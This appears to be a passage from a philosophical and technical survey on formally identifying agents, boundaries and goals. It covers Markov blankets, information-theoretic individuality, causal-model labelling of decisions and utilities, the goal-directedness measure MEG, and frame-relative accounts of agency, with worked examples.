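A Markov blanket can also include things that clearly lie outside the agent. When a doctor taps a patient's knee with a hammer, neurons in the spine respond and the leg kicks. A command from the patient's brain can activate the same neurons, so the graph has arrows into them from both the hammer and the command. If the command is treated as the internal state, its blanket contains the spinal neurons and their other parent, the hammer, which the usual labels would class as one of the patient's sensory states.

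The hammer hits a tendon, which then sends a signal to the spine, and adding that signal to the graph removes the hammer from the blanket. But a still closer cause can replace the signal, and so on down to the ions at the last nerve junction. Bruineberg and colleagues conclude that someone who uses a blanket to find an agent must already have a reason for preferring one graph to the others, and that this reason, more than the blanket, may determine where the boundary falls. Requiring that the system minimise free energy does not help either, since Baltieri and colleagues showed that even a Watt governor, which regulates the speed of a steam engine, can be described as minimising it.

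Defenders of the free energy principle responded in several ways. According to Bruineberg and colleagues' reply, Parr and Friston hold that any blanket exists only relative to a probabilistic model, while Ramstead holds that the two kinds of blanket are the same mathematical object in different uses. Neither answer explains how to choose the model. Wiese argues that the principle's main philosophical contribution is linking internal states to probabilities of external ones, and that most theories of mind assume a boundary. In *A continuity of Markov blanket interpretations under the Free Energy Principle*, Seth, Korbak and Tschantz (2022) accept the distinction but see a continuum between the two readings.

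Other commentators are more critical. Suzuki, Miyahara and Miyazono object that a living cell builds its own boundary, whereas the theory starts with a Markov blanket and describes what happens across it. *There is no “inference within a model”* argues that neither kind of blanket can settle whether minds extend beyond the head.

### Individuals as carriers of information

A different approach looks for systems that carry information about themselves into the future. In *The information theory of individuality* (2020), Krakauer, Bertschinger and colleagues divide a process into a candidate system S and its environment E, and measure how much each contributes to the system's next state. The mutual information I(A; B) is the number of bits that one variable provides about another. They define three kinds of individuality:

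- organismal: I(S_t; S_{t+1}), what the system's present reveals about its future,
- colonial: I(S_t; S_{t+1} | E_t), what it reveals to someone who already knows the environment,
- driven: I(E_t; S_{t+1} | S_t), what the environment adds for someone who already knows the system.

Three small systems show how these differ. The first is a switch that never moves and is equally likely to be on or off. The second is a display that shows whether the latest outdoor reading was cold or warm, where the weather has a 0.9 probability of staying the same from one step to the next. The third is a lamp that changes between on and off whenever a fair coin lands heads.

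| System | Organismal | Colonial | Driven |
|---|---|---|---|
| Switch that never moves | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| Display of the latest reading | 0.53 | 0 | 0.47 |
| Lamp controlled by coin tosses | 0 | 1 | 1 |

The display scores 0.53 bits on the organismal measure only because the weather is steady. It scores zero on the colonial measure because anyone who knows the weather knows what the display will show. The lamp's present state helps predict its next state only when the coin is also known, and the two together determine the next state completely.

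Krakauer and colleagues allow individuality to come in degrees and occur at many levels, from molecules to cultures, with or without a physical wall. Their measures can be used to compare different ways of dividing the same process and find those that score highly. But the measures don't identify agents, because the switch gets the highest possible score on the first two by doing nothing.

### Entities as patterns in space and time

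All of these methods assign a fixed set of variables to the system. In a 2018 thesis, Biehl argues that this is too restrictive. In a cellular automaton, a grid of cells that all follow the same rule, a pattern can move across the grid and leave its original cells behind. It may also exist in one possible history but not in another. A method that finds structures separately at each moment then has to match them up, and it has no clear way to do this when two similar patterns collide. Biehl therefore looks for entities among patterns that extend through both space and time. Each pattern specifies the values of particular variables at particular times.

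The idea is that every part of an entity should make the other parts more probable. Half a living organism, for example, is much rarer than a whole one. Let x be a pattern and π a division of it into two or more parts. The specific local integration of x with respect to π is

SLI_π(x) = log [ P(x) / ∏ P(part) ],

where the product runs over the parts in π. It is positive if the whole is more probable than it would be if the parts were independent. Complete local integration is the smallest value of SLI over all such divisions, and a pattern is an entity if this minimum is positive. Without the minimum, two unrelated things could count as one entity because each is tightly connected internally.

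The simplest world in the thesis consists of two independent bits that never change. Suppose each is equally likely to be 0 or 1, and consider three time steps, with logarithms to base 2:

| Pattern | Division into parts | P(whole) | Product of parts | SLI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First bit is always 1 | three single moments | 1/2 | 1/8 | 2 |
| First bit is always 1 | first moment, and the rest | 1/2 | 1/4 | 1 |
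| Both bits are always 1 | six single values | 1/4 | 1/64 | 4 |
| Both bits are always 1 | first moment, and the rest | 1/4 | 1/16 | 2 |
| Both bits are always 1 | first bit, and second bit | 1/4 | 1/4 | 0 |

The first pattern has a minimum of 1, so it is an entity. The second has a minimum of 0, because dividing it between the bits loses nothing. This gives the right answer, that this world contains two entities rather than one large one. A theorem in the thesis connects the two results. If a division of a whole history has no finer division with an equal or lower SLI, then each part of that division is completely integrated, as the two bits are here.

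The search quickly becomes impractical as patterns grow. A pattern of five cells over four time steps has 20 parts, which can be divided into groups in about 52 trillion ways. Biehl accepts that large systems would need considerable approximation.

Biehl then defines action and perception for any chosen set of entities. An entity acts at time t if some other possible history has the same surroundings at time t but a different entity in its place, and the two entities differ at the next step, either in their values or in which variables they occupy. The surroundings alone therefore don't determine what the entity does next.

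To define perception, we collect all the entities that share the same past up to time t. We then group the possible surroundings at that time by how probable they make each way the entity could continue. Surroundings in the same group count as the same perception because the differences between them don't affect the probabilities of what happens to the entity. In the usual loop of sensors and actions, this definition reduces to the ordinary notion of perception.

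These definitions work even if fixed laws determine everything, since the alternative to an action is another entity in another history. But they are easy to satisfy. The bit that is always 1 counts as acting at every step, because it could have been 0 throughout while the second bit stayed the same. It has only one perception, since the second bit never affects it. Biehl points out that a soap bubble is also an entity but not an agent, and leaves the definition of goals to later work.

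### A boundary between levels

*A Mathematical Formalization of Self-Determining Agency* places the boundary inside the system, between two levels of description. An agent's body and its surroundings both belong to a lower level of continuous physical quantities, and a separate law at a higher level makes it an agent. The paper sets aside how a system determines its own spatial boundary.

Its central claim is that the higher level can have causal force of its own. The obstacle is that higher-level facts normally supervene on lower-level ones, meaning that they can't change unless something below them changes. If the higher-level state is a function of the lower one, X = b(x), and the lower level evolves by x_{t+1} = p(x_t, X_t), we can substitute b(x_t) for X_t and get a law in x alone. The higher level then contributes nothing and is what philosophers call an epiphenomenon.

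To avoid this, the paper adds a list of symbols c that specifies which equation the system should satisfy. For example, if X and Y are neural networks, the list might require XY = YX, meaning that applying the networks in either order gives the same result. Feedback adjusts the networks' connection strengths to reduce the error, which is the difference between the two sides of the equation. The list changes by a separate law P, which the paper identifies with the "I" that starts an action. When P changes the list, the error changes, and the physical quantities change in response.

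In this model the list is a cause. If we intervene on it without touching the connection strengths at that moment, they will change later. But this doesn't give a higher level causal force of its own, because the list is independent of the lower level only by definition. Any real machine has to store the list in some physical part, such as a set of memory cells. If we count those cells and whatever updates them as part of the lower level, the list is again a function of that level. The paper's substitution then combines the two laws into one that has no separate higher level. One physical part is simply acting on another, as a punched card controls a loom.

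The paper's reply to an earlier argument of this kind, by the philosopher Jaegwon Kim, is that physics as a whole can be causally complete even if no single level is. This is true, but it also holds for ordinary machines. A heating controller, for example, might keep a living room as warm as the kitchen by day and as warm as the bedroom by night. The average temperatures are higher-level quantities, the controller reduces the difference between two of them, and an internal timer changes which two it compares. The controller seems to meet the formal conditions, although few people would call it self-determining. The paper gives no worked example to show what else is needed, and it concedes that it doesn't yet explain how a system could determine meaningful goals for itself.

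## How verdicts depend on the modeller's choices

Even after modellers agree on a system's boundary, they must choose which variables to include. Kenton and colleagues accept that this choice affects what their algorithms find. If a model omits an agent's utility but includes the variables that directly affect it, the algorithms label those variables as utilities. If a model omits a decision but includes the variables it directly affects, the algorithms label those variables as decisions.

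### The mouse with variables left out

The full model of the mouse on the ice has three variables: the mouse's choice, its position, and whether it gets the cheese. The mouse reverses its choice if the ice becomes so slippery that it usually ends up on the wrong side, so its policy responds to p, the probability that it reaches the square it chose. This response disappears once position no longer affects whether the mouse gets the cheese, which shows that position is only a means. If a modeller leaves out the cheese variable, the policy still responds to p, but the model no longer contains anything that position affects, so there is no link to cut. The response therefore passes the test for a terminal edge, and the algorithms label position as the utility, as if the mouse wanted to be on the right for its own sake.

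If the modeller leaves out the choice instead, the mechanism of position is the probability that the mouse ends up on the right. This is 0.75 when the cheese is usually on the right and 0.25 when it is usually on the left. The algorithms label position as the decision because this probability responds to where the cheese usually is, but only if position affects who gets the cheese. It looks like a badly made decision, because an agent that could pick its square would always pick the right when the cheese is usually there.

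| Variables in the model | Decision | Utility |
|---|---|---|
| Choice, position, cheese | choice | cheese |
| Choice, position | choice | position |
| Position, cheese | position | cheese |
| Choice, cheese | choice | cheese |
| Position | none | none |

A model with only position contains no agent, because no mechanism can respond to another. The algorithms can also fail to find an agent in the model with choice and position, though the reason is harder to notice. If the cheese is equally likely to be on either side, the mouse has no reason to care whether it slips, so its policy doesn't respond to p. An experimenter with the full model would discover the mistake by varying the cheese's location, but the smaller model has no variable for that location.

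Kenton and colleagues give an example in which the same variable can be a decision, a utility or a chance variable, depending on which other variables the model includes. A designer's blueprint determines what kind of thermometer gets built, which determines whether the readings are correct. With all three variables in the model, the blueprint is the decision, correctness is the utility and the thermometer is a chance variable. If the modeller leaves out the blueprint, the thermometer becomes the decision, and if the modeller leaves out correctness instead, it becomes the utility. Kenton and colleagues consider all three descriptions reasonable. The models are compatible because "the mechanism of the thermometer" means the way builders turn a blueprint into an instrument if the blueprint is included, and the overall probability of each kind of instrument if it isn't.

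They also offer advice on choosing variables. Each variable should matter to the question, and it should be clear how to measure and change both the variable and its mechanism. Its values should cover every possibility without overlapping. No value of one variable should logically exclude a value of another. This rule would exclude a model that contains both a list of numbers and their mean, although factored spaces handle that case easily. The advice excludes some bad models, but every row of the table above satisfies it.

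### The target of a goal-directedness score

Maximum entropy goal-directedness (MEG) measures how much better a goal predicts a system's choices than chance does. The modeller must choose a set of target variables but doesn't need to label mechanisms. *Measuring Goal-Directedness* acknowledges that the score depends heavily on the target variables.

Every deterministic policy gets the maximum score if the modeller includes both the system's actions and its observations in the target. A thermostat that reads "cold" or "warm" and turns a heater on or off has four deterministic rules: normal, reverse, always on and always off. For each rule, some utility function assigns 1 when the heater follows the rule and 0 when it doesn't. Each rule is the only optimal policy for its own utility function, so all four get the same goal-directedness score of log 2, or about 0.69, per reading, even though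 three of them describe a broken thermostat.

At the other extreme, a system can pursue something single-mindedly and score close to zero. Imagine a row of 100 holes with cheese in a random one. The mouse can see where the cheese is and always goes there. Its score depends on what the modeller records:

| Target variable | MEG |
|---|---|
| Whether the mouse gets the cheese | log 100 = 4.61 |
| Whether it ends up in the same half of the row as the cheese | log 2 = 0.69 |
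| Whether it avoids the hole furthest from the cheese | log (100/99) = 0.01 |
| Which hole it enters, with the cheese left out | 0 |

In the second row, the best prediction is that the mouse picks at random among the 50 holes in the correct half, which is only twice as good as guessing among all 100. In the third row, 99 holes are equally good. In the last row, the mouse enters every hole equally often, so no fixed preference among holes predicts its choices better than chance.

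A more detailed target can never lower the score. Any utility function of a coarse variable is also a utility function of the finer variable it summarises, so the finer one allows at least as many predictions. A modeller can therefore raise the score by adding detail, up to the extreme case of the thermostat. The score also depends on how finely the modeller describes the decision. If we record only which half of the row the mouse enters, the mouse has two options and can't score more than 0.69.

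*Measuring Goal-Directedness* treats MEG as a measure of how much evidence a chosen set of variables provides about a policy. On this reading, all the scores in the table are correct, but a low score is reassuring only if the modeller has good reason to think they chose the right variables.

### Agency relative to a frame

Abel and colleagues argue that no definition of agency can avoid this dependence. They take the three conditions of Barandiaran and colleagues, split the last in two, and argue that each of the resulting four properties depends on a commitment that the system does not determine. They call these four commitments a reference frame.

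Individuality requires a boundary between the agent and its surroundings. Abel and colleagues repeat an example from the physicist Niels Bohr, in which a person holds a stick. The stick may belong with the person or with the surroundings, depending on what the person is doing. Similarly, if a learning program uses a neural network, we could include the whole network and its random number generator in the agent, or only the last few layers. Abel and colleagues cite a proof by Jiang that important quantities, including which policy is optimal, can change with this boundary.

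To be an agent, a system must also be the source of its actions. A bird seems to be the source of its flapping, while a wall knocked over by a wrecking ball does not seem to be the source of its fall. For this condition, Abel and colleagues rely on the work of Kenton and colleagues, whose method identifies the source of an action only relative to the causal variables the modeller chooses.

The third property is having a goal. Any behaviour fits some goal, so a rock could have the goal of rolling downhill. Calling such goals meaningless requires a further principle, such as a preference for simple goals or for goals that help predict behaviour.

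Finally, an agent must adapt. A policy that gives a different action in each state adapts if every change of output counts as adaptation, but not if only a change in its rule for choosing actions counts. Abel and colleagues cite their earlier theorem that any policy can qualify or fail to qualify, depending on which changes count.

The argument is strongest for the causal variables, where the mouse provides a worked example. It is less surprising that the verdict changes with the boundary, since the boundary determines which system we are asking about. Abel and colleagues anticipate this objection and reply that their case rests on all four properties. But what counts as a meaningful goal or as adaptation seems to depend partly on definition. Two people may agree on everything a fixed policy does and still disagree about whether it "adapts". This shows that the word needs a definition, and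 everyone can use the same one.

Abel and colleagues also call the commitments arbitrary, but a commitment isn't arbitrary just because somebody has to make it. They leave open which principles for choosing a frame are defensible, and suggest that predictive or explanatory power could be one. If one frame can be better than another, the choice isn't arbitrary. They describe their argument as purely philosophical and leave a proof and an exact definition of a frame to later work.

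Other recent definitions build in some of this relativity. *Plasticity as the Mirror of Empowerment* (2025) defines an agent as any function from past signals to probabilities of actions, relative to fixed sets of actions and observations. Swapping the two sets turns every agent into an environment and vice versa, much as transposing a Cartesian frame does. *An Introduction to Causal Reinforcement Learning* (2026) makes the division between a model's variables and its unmodelled background specific to each agent. This works well when we already know which agent we are modelling, but it would be circular as a way to discover agents, because we would need to know the agent's point of view before we could list the variables.

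### The case against measuring goals

Rajcic and Søgaard go further and conclude that no measure of goal-directedness can be objective. One of their reasons is that goals are rarely specific enough to measure. For example, if a mouse wants cheese, it is unclear whether cream cheese would satisfy the goal, or whether legally owning the cheese would be enough.

Behavioural tests can also fail to separate what a system wants from what it can do. A stone that wanted cheese would behave like any other stone, because it cannot move. Rajcic and Søgaard accept that comparing a system's results with its abilities, as Everitt and colleagues do for language models, could in theory handle this case. Adding a second mouse creates a harder case. If the second mouse walks away from the cheese, the first has to work out whether the second is bluffing or has a poor sense of smell, and a diagram with a single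 agent cannot represent this.

Looking for a goal inside the system brings different problems, because a goal can take many internal forms and may lie partly outside the system. A mouse might learn to look for anything yellow and so search for cheese without representing cheese. An astronaut who thinks she is flying to the Evening Star is flying to Venus, even if she doesn't know they are the same. Rajcic and Søgaard also cite research by El-Gaby and colleagues in which mice's brains tracked progress through a task, and the mice did not need an explicit representation of the goal to reach it.

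Rajcic and Søgaard propose studying goal-directed behaviour in simulations with many agents. Researchers would watch for features such as persistence and sensitivity to norms, without first deciding what the agents want. A dangerous mistake in a simulation harms nobody, which is also why trainee pilots use simulators. Rajcic and Søgaard mention one good objection. People keep finding new uses for AI agents, so a simulation that is realistic today may not stay so.

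The proposal also requires an observer to specify what persists before calling behaviour persistent. A mouse that turns left to get round a new wall persists in approaching the cheese but not in walking straight ahead. The simulation therefore still depends on the choice of variables.

Rajcic and Søgaard also overstate how hard it is to answer their questions about cheese. An experimenter can replace the cheese with cream cheese, move it to another grid or delay the meal, and see what the mouse does. This will never settle every detail of a goal, but it can rule out many candidates. Rajcic and Søgaard are still open to using the measures as practical tools, provided that researchers state their assumptions and choose suitable settings.

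### Relative quantities and real patterns

A quantity can depend on a frame of reference and still be objective. If a passenger walks forwards at 5 km/h relative to a train moving at 100 km/h, the passenger's speed relative to the ground is 105 km/h. Everyone who uses the same frame gets the same number, and a simple rule converts speeds from one frame to another.

Agency resembles velocity in that people who use the same model reach the same verdict, as observers in the same frame measure the same velocity. Any two experimenters who model only the mouse's position and the cheese will find that position is the decision, whatever they expected. It is more doubtful whether we can convert verdicts between models as we convert velocities between frames. The rule for missing variables predicts how some labels will change, but it works in only one direction. We can always convert a passenger's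 speed back, but we can't recover the mouse's choice, or even the fact that there is an agent, from a model that contains only its position.

*To Throw a Stone with Six Birds* (2026) defends a definition of agency that is relative to the modeller's choices. The modeller fixes what counts as outside the system, which coarse states to treat as objects, how far ahead to look, and how the system maintains itself. Given these choices, a system is an agent if it has states from which it can keep itself safe, its coarse description remains stable over the chosen period, and it can affect the outside without leaving the safe states. The paper denies that the choices amount to "an arbitrary observer effect", because they are part of specifying the level of description, and it compares systems only under the same choices.

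Dennett addresses the worry that agency is only in the eye of the beholder in his reply about the Martian physicist. In the version quoted in *Contextual emergence of intentionality* (2014), he calls the patterns that the Martians would miss "something perfectly objective".

Dennett (1991), in *Real Patterns*, makes this more exact with six pictures, each made of 900 black or white dots. All six start from the same design of alternating black and white blocks, with different amounts of random noise. A plain list of dots takes 900 bits. The alternative is to state the design in a few words and list the exceptions. In an ideal code, the exceptions take about 73 bits at 1% noise, 422 at 10% and 730 at 25%. At 50% noise they take all 900, and there is no pattern left. Whether a shorter description exists is a fact about the picture, even if nobody has noticed it.

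*Computational Mechanics* credits Dennett with making inexact predictors central to an account of what patterns are, although the account lacks mathematical detail. Simpler predictors are usually less accurate, and the most interesting patterns simplify a great deal while losing little accuracy. Two observers who accept different amounts of error may therefore describe the same mouse differently, but neither can choose how often their description is wrong.

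In *Everett and Structure*, the philosopher David Wallace proposes that any pattern is real if theories that include it explain and predict well. Physicists accept quasi-particles, which are collective vibrations in a crystal that behave much like particles, on the same kind of evidence as ordinary particles. By this standard, a mouse's desire for cheese is real if it helps us predict what the mouse will do.

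One objection is that any set of data can be divided into pattern and noise in infinitely many ways, so the choice between them rests entirely on usefulness, which depends on one's purpose. A stricter criterion would also require that a short program can translate the system's physical states into the pattern. This would exclude interpretations whose complexity is all in the translation.

Some researchers want to base agency on the system itself rather than on a description of it. *A Matter of Time* (2026) contrasts a machine, whose goal usually comes from outside, with a self-maintaining organisation, whose most basic goal is to become and remain viable. Agency, in the paper's account, also requires the organisation to adjust its possible interactions in light of what hasn't happened yet. A modeller wouldn't have to choose a living thing's basic goal, but would still have to determine which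 processes belong to the organisation and what counts as remaining viable.

The modeller still has to choose a description when examining mechanisms instead of behaviour, as *A Mathematical Formalization of Self-Determining Agency* and *A Quantifiable Information-Processing Hierarchy Provides a Necessary Condition for Detecting Agency* recommend. For example, the actor and critic can count as two agents or one, even though we know exactly how they work.

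### What could select the variables

The best candidate so far is prediction under intervention. The full model of the mouse and the one that omits the cheese both correctly predict what the mouse does when the ice changes. If someone moves the cheese to the left, the full model predicts that the mouse will change direction, but the smaller model can only treat this as an unexplained change in preference from right to left. A goal that stays the same under more interventions is the better explanation, and which goal that is does not depend on an observer's preference. *Measuring Goal-Directedness* leaves tests of this kind to future work.

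The causal abstraction test that Jørgensen and colleagues use can reject a coarse description, as it does for countries ruled by a random dictator. But it accepts the one-agent model of the actor and critic without ruling out the detailed one, so it doesn't always settle which model to use. The modeller also has to decide which interventions to translate and, if the match is only approximate, how much error to allow. Jørgensen and colleagues think both decisions depend on context.

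A coarse description can make a system seem to adapt when it does not. Suppose a heater follows a fixed rule: it runs on freezing days and stays off on cool and warm ones. A modeller records only whether a day is "cold", which covers both freezing and cool days. If half the cold days are freezing, the heater runs on 50% of cold days. If the climate gets harsher and 90% of them are freezing, it runs on 90%. In the coarse model, the heater seems to have changed its policy in response to the harsher climate.

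This is why the theorem of Jørgensen and colleagues that rules out agents built from independent mechanisms applies only if the translation does not merge different values of the variables that the supposed agent responds to. Using "cold" for both freezing and cool violates this condition. The heater would also fail the tests of Kenton and colleagues, because its apparent response to the climate would continue even if running it had no effect on anything.

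Another proposal, the natural abstraction hypothesis associated with John Wentworth, holds that different observers of the same world will tend to settle on the same variables. A simple theorem supports it. Suppose one observer uses a variable L that can be calculated from either of two separate parts of the world, X₁ and X₂, and another observer uses a variable M such that X₁ and X₂ are independent once M is known. Then M determines L. Given M, the value of L calculated from X₁ must be independent of the value calculated from X₂. Since these are the same value, L is independent of itself given M, which is possible only if L is constant once M is known.

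The temperature of a gas comes close to meeting these conditions. It can be determined almost exactly from either half of the container, so any observer who can explain why the two halves match must have a variable that contains the temperature. An agent's decision may not meet the conditions. If the only traces of the mouse's choice are its position and whether it got the cheese, neither is enough to determine the choice, because the mouse may have slipped. The choice then fails the condition on L, even though it is the decision in the full model. The theorem also applies only where a suitable L exists, and it does not guarantee that an agent's decisions and utilities are variables of this kind.
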